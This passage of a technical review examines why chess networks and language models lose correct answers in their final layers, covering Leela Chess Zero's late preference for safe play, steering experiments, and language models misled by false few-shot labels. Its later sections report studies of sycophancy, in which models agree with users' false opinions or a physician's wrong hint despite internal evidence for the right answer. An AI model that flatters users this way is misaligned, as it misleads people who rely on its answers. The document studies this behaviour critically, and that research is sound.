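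Facts are less open to this objection because their answers are mostly rarer words. On correctly recalled facts with three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as when "City" follows "New York". Arithmetic answers also appear later when the problem is harder. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the correct result of a large addition appeared around layers 35 to 40 of a model whose last layer is layer 44, while results of smaller additions appeared as early as layer 26.

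*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* controls difficulty more closely by using short stories about families. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. This example takes two steps, and others take up to ten. The model must answer with one of 14 family words, and the logit lens shows its prediction at each layer.

In all the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the readings turned into family words around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, it started to rise at the same layer for stories of every length, but these models solved few of the stories.

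Further training could change this timing. The study trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories in two ways. When training could change all the weights, the models solved short stories at earlier layers than long ones but lost their general ability to predict text. When it could change only a small set of weights added to the attention parts, the models kept that ability and solved all the stories at similar depths. The need to handle ordinary text may therefore limit how much a model can vary the depth at which it solves different questions.

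The largest loss of correct answers in any of these language-model studies also occurred on the family stories. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers but ended at 10%. There were 100 stories of that length, so about 40 or more went from right to wrong. The final output was often a string of underscores, like a blank on a form, rather than a different relative. The study suggests that this is partly because Microsoft trained the model to expect a chat format, which the prompts did not use. In such cases, the last layers may have replaced a correct answer without reaching a different conclusion about the family.

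## Interventions that test why the chess network drops correct moves

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find which moves Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, favours at each layer. They call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network solves it at some earlier layer but not in its final output. The network may never have worked out that answer, although the name implies that it did. In the 8,648 forgotten puzzles they collected for closer study, 77% of the correct moves were checks and 78% were captures, so a layer that merely favours such moves would often be right by luck. If a later layer then drops the lucky move, the network loses nothing it had calculated.

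A trajectory can look the same whether the network calculated a move or chose it by luck, but interventions can help to distinguish the two. If the network favours a move because of what follows it, removing information about the follow-up should make the move less likely.

### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already looked for such a dependence in Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the policy network alone, without the search that normally runs with it. The network represents each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations on one square at a time.

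In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network plays the knight move because of the mate, its activations on h4 should affect the choice, even though no piece moves there until the third move, counting both players' moves. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so that the obvious move was rarely the answer.

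Their first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, in a way that made Leela much less likely to choose the correct move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original one. They measured the effect as the drop in the log-odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

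The second test blocked information carried by attention heads. Each layer has 24 heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the weight that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's was often the largest. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads link squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. On puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the information these heads carry away from the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

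Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the third move's target square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes became less accurate with distance, but even for the seventh move they were more accurate than on a random network. Cruz also patched the third-move square of one line of play in positions where Leela gave two lines about equal probability. This often raised the odds of the other line's first move, which suggests that the network's choice depends on how both lines continue.

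### Calculation or stored patterns

These results don't establish that Leela searches. Jenner and colleagues tested a single line per position and don't claim that the network compares several lines. Cruz offers evidence of comparison, but concedes that the methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A stored pattern can span several moves. A network might have learned thousands of arrangements of the form "a knight can go here, and then a rook can reach there". To recognise one, it must use information about the later squares, so it would pass the patching, attention and probe tests even without a general procedure. A general procedure should transfer better to unfamiliar positions, because stored patterns have to be learned from examples.

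Cruz's results are mixed. Head L12H12 carries information back from the fifth move much as it does from the third, as a reusable step would. But different arrangements of squares depend on different heads, and for some arrangements no single head mattered much. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examined another chess network, trained to copy moves. It followed the rules in positions far from its training data, but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. The network therefore generalised beyond memorised positions, but less than a general search would.

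The choice of puzzles also limits the look-ahead findings. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47% in the unfiltered collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

The dispute over whether the network searches matters less for correct moves that the network drops. Calculating a line and recalling a stored multi-move pattern both use information about the follow-up, while a habit of giving check does not. The tests can therefore rule out simple luck without settling whether the network calculates or recalls a pattern.

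### The same tests on forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues selected forgotten puzzles by nearly the same rules. The weaker network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5%, which removes many puzzles that start with an obvious check or capture. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. This ensures that the network can finish the combination, though it may not have anticipated the later moves when choosing the first.

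The patching results followed the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, until about layer 11. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present when patching this square did more damage than 95% of patches to a random square. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, compared with 5% expected by chance.

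Cutting the look-ahead entry in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting this one entry had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. On the forgotten puzzles, probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that difference comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten set.

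These tests show that information about the follow-up is present and still supports the correct move, which keeps some probability in the final output. They don't show that this information is why the move ranked first earlier. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They cut attention entries and checked whether the move still ranked first there.

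| Entries cut | Correct move loses its lead |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The most-attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The most-attended other entry in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

The information can also travel by other routes, so 44.4% is a lower bound on how often the move depended on look-ahead. But the correct move's lead was often narrow, with a median probability of 0.39, so a small drop could move it out of first place. Cutting the entry in L12H12 lowered the log-odds by more than 1 in only 14.7% of cases. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for forgotten puzzles in general, though it could still explain any particular one. In more than half of these 2,068 puzzles, the cuts did not show that the move needed look-ahead.

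The results also limit what a researcher can infer from finding an algorithm inside a network. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, but the same signs of the algorithm also appear when Leela fails. Cruz had similarly found that L12H12 carried information back along the best line even in puzzles where Leela chose a different move. Knowing only that the mechanism was active would not have been enough to predict the move.

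### What the value head registers

Sandmann and colleagues go further and conclude that the network computes the correct solution and then doesn't use it. Leela's value head, a second output that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, gives some reason for caution. Its average estimate of the chance of winning was 21.6% at forgotten positions, compared with 63.0% at solved ones. After the solution's first move, the average for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. In one mate in two, the winning queen sacrifice had a probability of 57% at layer 13 but ended at 35.99%, just behind a pawn move at 36.12%. The estimated chance of winning was 8% before the sacrifice and 99% after it. If the network had already worked out the mate, one might expect the estimate before the sacrifice to be high too.

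Sandmann and colleagues reply that the value head estimates how play will go, and Leela is unlikely to play the winning move. When they averaged the win chances after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probability for each, they got 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The two heads are therefore consistent, but both use the last layer's output, where the correct move no longer ranks first. Applying the value head at the layer where that move ranks first would better test whether the network had detected a win or only a promising move.

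### Where the move loses its lead

After the last layer's attention step, the network still solved 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, so in those cases the feed-forward step that follows (the MLP) must have displaced the correct move. In ordinary positions, too, this step adds a far larger vector than the feed-forward steps before it.

In the remaining 36.6%, the correct move had already lost the lead by then. It led at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. If the 63.4% refers to the same set, the last attention step returns the correct move to first place in about a fifth of the puzzles, net of any in which it loses the lead, and the feed-forward step then displaces it again. The final override is therefore often the last of several changes to the leading move.

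### A preference for safe play

In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, but the network ends up choosing a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the network has learned to prefer safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

To measure it, they borrowed chess concepts from Stockfish 8, an older engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. It scores features such as king safety and threats in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If $c(s)$ is the score of a concept in position $s$, and move $m$ leads to position $s'$, the move changes the concept by $\Delta c_m = c(s') - c(s)$. A layer's concept preference is the average change under that layer's move probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$:

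$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose three moves change the safety of the player's own king by +20, 0 and −40 centipawns. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a preference of 4 + 0 − 20 = −16. If the final layer gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the preference rises to 12 + 0 − 4 = +8. The formula uses only the moves and their probabilities, so it requires no assumption about how the network represents king safety.

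In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This shift occurs in ordinary positions as well as puzzles, and the moves decoded from those same layers also become much stronger. We can't conclude from this shift alone that a preference for safe play causes the network to drop correct moves, because many things change in those layers at once.

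Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar explanation by a different method. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, in a position where White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues broke the computation into simpler features and suppressed them to see which moves they supported. They traced this split to excessive weight on defensive considerations around a pawn near White's king. This supports the safe-play account, but the evidence comes from a single position and does not show that the checkmating move ranked first at an earlier layer.

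### Steering towards aggression

If a preference for safety displaces the correct moves, weakening it should bring them back. Sandmann and colleagues computed the direction in the activations that most increases the final layer's concept preference, averaged over ordinary game positions. They then added a multiple of this direction at every square:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, n_\ell\, \hat{v}$$

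Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, $n_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the preference. The best setting weakened the preference for countering the opponent's threats at layer 13, with $\alpha = -0.5$, so the added vector was half as long as the average activation.

Steering raised the solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. To avoid choosing a steering strength that happened to suit these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeatedly chose the strength on one random half and measured the result on the other. They then removed the puzzles that the forgotten set shared with the general set, applied the fixed strength to the rest, and recovered 71.7% of them.

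Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, had much less effect. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the selection procedure on all of Stockfish's concepts, it selected a safety-related one in each of 200 random splits. Because 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, a concept might work merely because it marks such moves. Concepts more closely tied to these moves did steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety concepts steered better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers.

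These controls make it likely that the direction is related to threats and risk, but they don't show that it helps by undoing an override. The same setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Given the total of 519, these rates imply about 280 recovered forgotten puzzles and 240 that had never been solved, so nearly half of the gains had no earlier solution to restore. Steering may simply make the network choose attacking moves more often, which helps on tactical puzzles in general.

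Steering may recover forgotten puzzles at a higher rate than never-solved ones because the network's final output was already closer to the correct move. In the larger forgotten set, that move still had a median final probability of 0.16, so a general push towards attacking moves could often make it the top choice again. A fairer comparison would match forgotten and never-solved puzzles by the final probability of the correct move. If steering still recovered more of the forgotten ones, the earlier solution would probably have contributed.

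Steering at a much earlier layer gives better support for the override account. Pushing layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, although the network then failed 186 puzzles it had solved before. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability changed little through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log-odds arose in the final layer. Steering therefore recovered these puzzles mostly by weakening the final layer's effect, not by strengthening the solution in earlier layers. This result does not apply to puzzles that no layer had solved.

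### What the training target asks for

Training might also have taught the final layer to drop correct moves. Leela's policy learns to match the results of a tree search, which tries out moves and visits the promising ones most often. If the search itself avoided sacrifices, a network trained to match it would avoid them too. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every puzzle and compared its distribution of visits with the predictions of the last two layers.

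| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move leads at layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Training loss at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Training loss at the final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Layer 13 closer to the target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The training target strongly favours the move that the network drops, so the objective does not cause the failure on these positions. The positions probably never appeared in Leela's training data. The network generalises poorly to them because it applies a preference that lowered the loss on the training games but raises it here.

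The final layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about 0.5 on solved ones. Since there are nearly three times as many solved puzzles, the average over both sets falls by 0.23. An averaged loss allows this trade-off. Sandmann and colleagues classed the puzzles by the final layer's answer, which exaggerates the contrast. Any layer that changed predictions at random would also look harmful on the puzzles it got wrong and helpful on those it got right. The 93.1% figure doesn't have this problem, since it comes from the search.

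How much the final layer helps also depends on how much search follows. When the engine evaluates one position and plays the policy's top move, the final layer solves 73% of the two sets combined and layer 13 solves 68%. With eight positions, a search guided by layer 13's policy finds 75.3% of the forgotten solutions, compared with 53.7% for the final layer's. Layer 13 also nearly matches the final layer on solved puzzles, with 98.6%, so it leads overall, 92% to 88%. With 2,048 positions, both versions find over 99% of the forgotten solutions. These totals exclude puzzles that no layer solved and all ordinary chess.

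### Puzzles and ordinary games

Every puzzle has a winning move, and the filters used here favour winning moves that look bad at first. Most game positions have no such move, and most sacrifices lose material for nothing. Suppose an intermediate layer ranks a sacrifice first in 100 game positions and the sacrifice works in 20. A final layer that rejects all 100 sacrifices is right 80 times, but it is wrong every time on a puzzle collection that contains only the 20 that work. The lost answers in such a collection are real errors, but their number is weak evidence of whether the late shift towards safety is a mistake overall.

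In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) provide evidence that a network can get better at solving puzzles while getting worse at playing games. They trained a stronger Leela network further in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost about 260 points of Elo, the usual measure of playing strength. A player rated 260 points below an opponent can expect to score about 18%. This result means that a higher solve rate is not evidence of better play, but it doesn't directly estimate how much steering would weaken play, because puzzle training changes far more than a preference for safety.

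Some of the missed tactics can be recovered without weakening the network's play. Miłosz and colleagues also trained the network by self-play, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. The solution had been the original network's second choice in 71% of its failures, and most of the solutions that the new training recovered were such near misses. It recovered none to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that learning from game results corrects the late override, but they measured only the final output, not the layers that produced it.

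Sandmann and colleagues tested steering only on puzzles. A match between the steered and unsteered networks, starting from ordinary openings, would show whether the preference for safety helps or hurts Leela's results in full games.

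## Language models led away from a correct answer

Sandmann and colleagues had to intervene in the chess network to tell calculated moves from lucky ones. The comparison is simpler with language models, because a researcher can ask the same question twice and add misleading text to one of the prompts. If the two trajectories match up to some layer and then diverge, the misleading text caused the divergence.

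The model may not have had the right answer before the trajectories separated. The misleading text may displace an answer that was already leading, or it may determine the output before any answer leads. Researchers often call both cases an "override", but the model loses an answer only in the first.

### False examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, started this line of work with few-shot classification, in which the prompt contains worked examples before the question. They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or detecting hate speech. To mislead the models, they rotated the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was called "negative" and vice versa. With 40 such examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, was 28 percentage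 points less accurate than with correctly labeled ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label the examples suggested, so it was copying their pattern and not just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then decoded every layer with the logit lens. Accuracy with correct and false examples was similar in the early layers and diverged at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, this was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. After that layer, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. GPT-J's predictions at layer 16 were more accurate than its final output on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B's predictions at layer 19 were more accurate than its final output on all 14.

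The lens's bias is an unlikely explanation, because Halawi and colleagues corrected for constant preferences. On a two-label task, they counted a label as the answer when its probability was above that label's own median over the dataset, so favouring "positive" for every review would not raise a layer's accuracy.

The table shows average accuracy over the 14 datasets. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

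| Model and examples | Full model | Late attention heads removed | Late MLPs removed | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL, false | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, false | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

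When the prompt contained false examples, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points. So on average, at least one input in ten had the right answer at that layer and a wrong one at the end. Removing only the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late MLPs hardly helped. This suggests that the harm from GPT-J's late layers comes mainly from attention.

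The late heads account for only part of the harm from false examples. False examples lower GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, and removing the late heads recovers 10 of them. In the middle of the network, at layer 16, accuracy was already 16 points lower with false examples than with correct ones, and the last layers widen that gap.

The effect was also much smaller in the other two models. In GPT-NeoX, stopping early gained 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5, and removing the late heads gained nothing.

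### Heads that copy the labels

To find the attention heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class as the question and copy their labels. They call these false induction heads. Each head received a score based on $a_i$, its attention from the question to the label of example $i$:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} a_i$$

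Here $K$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels from the same class and a total of 0.2 on labels from the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the three classes scores 0.

The researchers computed the scores on a toy dataset with labels such as "sport" for vegetables, then switched off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. On the 14 real datasets, this shrank the gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average, with little loss on correct prompts. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The heads were chosen on one dataset and tested on others, so the result can't be due to picking whichever heads happened to work. The five heads also raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, while the average difference for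 random sets of five was −0.04.

It is less clear that the copying is a mistake. If 40 examples in a row call positive reviews "negative", a user may well want the next positive review to be called "negative" too. To test whether the model treats the labels as arbitrary names, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". With these labels, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. So the early layers' advantage depends on the ordinary meaning of the label words, and the late layers bring in the meaning the prompt gives them.

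This defence of the late layers fails when the examples have random labels, because there is no pattern to follow and the user gains nothing when the late layers lose correct answers. GPT-J scored 15 points lower with random labels, and stopping early helped there too.

### One label for every example

Liu (2026) reports a larger reversal in *In-Context Fixation*. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters had to name an animal from a description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", after eight examples that were all labeled "cat". They chose "dog" over "cat" for at most 12% of dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% in control prompts with equal numbers of both labels.

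Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. With the all-"cat" examples, accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the right answer and then overrides it.

However, accuracy also fell in the control, from about 100% to 49%. Because this drop of about 51 points occurred without misleading labels, only the other 49 points can be attributed to them in this comparison, and roughly half of the apparent override needs a different explanation.

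The 100% accuracy in the middle layers may come from the lens itself. Liu measured accuracy only on dog descriptions, so a layer where the lens always ranked "dog" first would score 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions controls for bias, because both use the same lens and target token. This holds for the difference between the conditions at the end, but not for the 100% in the middle, which a constant preference for "dog" would produce in both. Applying the lens to cat descriptions would settle the matter. If it ranked "cat" first at layers 9 to 11, those layers would be responding to the description. Llama-3.2-1B does well on the task without any examples, so an early correct answer is plausible, but the 100% is weak evidence for it.

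Activation patching doesn't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a control prompt for the same question. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost exactly the control's 0.44. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing five layers recovered 89% of the difference. These results show which layers the labels act through, but not that "dog" was the top prediction before those layers.

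The Llama result complicates the idea that the override happens late. The five layers are 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15, so part of the labels' influence enters the residual stream at or before the layers where the lens shows perfect accuracy, though the lens apparently doesn't detect it there.

Copying a single false label can't fully explain the wrong answers either. When Liu labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. The models seem to treat the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers, which is often sensible for such a prompt. They also weight the most recent example heavily. Placing one correct example immediately before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing it at the start of the prompt had no effect.

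### A user who is wrong

False examples are rare in ordinary use, but users often state mistaken opinions. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with such opinions sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for it by adding a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

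To follow the choice through the layers, they computed a score for each option $x$ from the four logits $l_A$ to $l_D$ that the logit lens gives:

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Logits of 3, 1, 0 and −1 become scores of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The leading option always scores 1, however small its lead, so only an average over many questions can show that no option is favoured.

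Llama-3.1-8B did not strongly favour either the correct answer or the user's in its first ten layers. The scores for prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer's score rose when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it contained one, the score of the user's answer rose instead, and on average the correct answer never gained a strong lead. Despite their paper's title, Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion prevents the model from forming a preference for the truth.

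*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes the same pattern. After layer 16, the probability of the correct answer rises sharply on plain prompts, while on prompts with a false opinion, the probability of the user's answer rises sharply. The paper separates two steps. First, the opinion enters the residual stream at the last position in a form the output head can't decode. Then the model writes an answer in a form the output head can decode. The logit lens detects only the second step, so two trajectories can look identical even when the stream already contains the information that will separate them.

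This timing fits the results on multiple-choice questions without misleading prompts, where commitment was abrupt and Llama-3.1-8B's decisive layer was layer 18 on everyday reasoning questions. The opinion seems to determine which answer the model commits to, rather than reversing an earlier commitment.

Wang and colleagues also used activation patching in both directions. Replacing Llama's activations on an opinion prompt with those from the plain prompt lowered agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse replacement raised it to 47%. They take this as proof that late layers cause sycophancy. But they patched at layer 32, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A patch there replaces the vector that goes into the output head, so it passes on the other prompt's answer no matter which layer produced it. Patching at layers 16 to 19, where the scores separate, would test their claim.

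A model may detect that a user is wrong even if the correct answer is never its top prediction at any layer. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for attention heads that respond both to false statements and to users' false beliefs. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 most important heads were the same for the two tasks. Switching off the shared heads raised the rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%.

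So these heads help the model resist a false belief. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cases in the paper's title, because the increase from 28% to 81% comes from questions on which the intact model had disagreed with the user. It doesn't show that the heads detected the error in the original 28%. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that the correct answer was ever the model's top prediction in those cases.

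### Hints from a doctor

Stronger evidence that models lose a correct answer comes from Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three models medical exam questions, followed by a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. When that person was a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B kept only 15% of the correct answers it had given without a hint, Qwen3-8B 29% and Gemma-2-9B 34%. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

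Joswin and colleagues located the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. It was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. Such a layer exists whenever the hinted letter leads by that margin at the final layer, so finding one doesn't show that the correct letter led earlier. In Llama, layer 17 is also close to the depth at which answers normally appear.

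The probes are more informative. The researchers trained them to identify the correct letter on prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma switched to the hinted answer, the probes' accuracy was above 90% before the crossover and about 5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The activations before the crossover therefore still indicated the correct letter, even though Gemma went on to give the hinted one.

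Joswin and colleagues overstate this result when they call it the erasure of knowledge. The model gave the correct letter on all the questions in this comparison when there was no hint, so a probe could do well by detecting which letter the model is about to give. After the crossover, such a probe would detect the hinted letter, and its accuracy would fall below chance even if the correct answer were still present in another form. A probe trained on the hinted prompts could test whether it is.

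One of their own examples also suggests that the hint doesn't erase the model's medical knowledge. When prompted to reason in writing about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly worked out that urine acidity, ammonium and potassium would be high and bicarbonate low, with or without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose an option in which bicarbonate is high, contradicting its own reasoning.

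The hint's effect also differs from the chess network's preference for safe play, which a single direction could weaken. Adding each question's own difference in activations (with the hint minus without) to its run without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches. Adding the average difference across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no more than adding a random vector did.

The result for the physician conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that a user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points. Joswin and colleagues suggest that titles such as "physician" carry an authority that descriptions of skill do not. Their experts also worked in the field of the question, and their hints were in the third person and came after the question instead of before it. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and no experiment has varied them one at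 a time. The third person is an unlikely cause, though, because Wang and colleagues found that "they believe" produced less agreement than "I believe".

### Wrong counts without a misleading prompt

Late layers can lead a model away from a correct answer even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct counts were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%, and most models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models gave all three counts about equally often.

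In most layers, probes nevertheless recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, but still far more accurate than the model itself. So some of the information is lost before it reaches that position, and the model answers without using much of the rest.

To find out where the correct count loses support, the paper followed the gap between two probabilities:

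$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

On questions the models got wrong, the gap grew mostly in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened it by about 7.5 percentage points, and the final attention heads widened it by only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads added 9 points, the final MLP added 8, and the MLP before it added 4. The paper describes these parts as a circuit that suppresses the correct answer.

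Qwen's last layers may simply push towards "1" whatever the word is, which would explain the results equally well. This would look like suppression of the correct answer when the true count is 2 or 3, and like support when it is 1. An average over wrong answers includes only the cases that look like suppression. The measure also doesn't show how often the correct count led at an earlier layer, so the number of lost answers is unknown. The study does establish that these models contain information about the count that their last layers fail to turn into an answer.

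### Does scale remove the reversal?

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Pandey compared three models of different sizes on prompts in which a user states a false belief. For each model, he separated the trials where it corrected the user from those where it agreed. He then used the logit lens to measure the log-odds between the two possible answers at every layer, and subtracted the average for the agreeing trials from the average for the correcting trials.

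| Model | Layers | Largest difference | Where it occurs | Difference in the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.1 | Layer 19 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.6 | Layer 30 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.9 | Layer 80 | 1.9 |

In the two smaller models, the difference peaks and then falls by about half. In Llama-3.1-70B, it is largest at the last layer. Pandey interprets the peak as a sign that the model first finds the right answer and then overrides it. Pandey also suggests that in large models this step is no longer separate and is instead spread over many layers.

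If that is right, we can infer little about large models from the late reversals in small ones. But the measure can't show whether an override happened, because it compares different trials instead of following one trial through the layers. Suppose the log-odds in favour of correcting the user are +6 in both groups of trials halfway through the layers, and end at +6 in the trials where the model corrects the user and −2 in those where it agrees. The second group shows a clear override, but the difference between the groups still grows from 0 to 8 and is largest at the end, as in Llama-3.1-70B.

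Now suppose the two groups' log-odds are +12 and −8 halfway through and +5 and −4 at the end. The difference falls from 20 to 9, much as it does in Gemma-2-2B, but neither group changes its answer. We therefore can't use the peak, or its absence in the largest model, to judge whether a model lost correct answers.

The three curves still differ. Model size is only one possible reason, but Pandey's other experiments support it somewhat. Switching off 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B nearly tripled its sycophancy, whereas replacing the outputs of 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages had no clear effect. The larger model may have more spare routes for the same information, though the two interventions are not identical.

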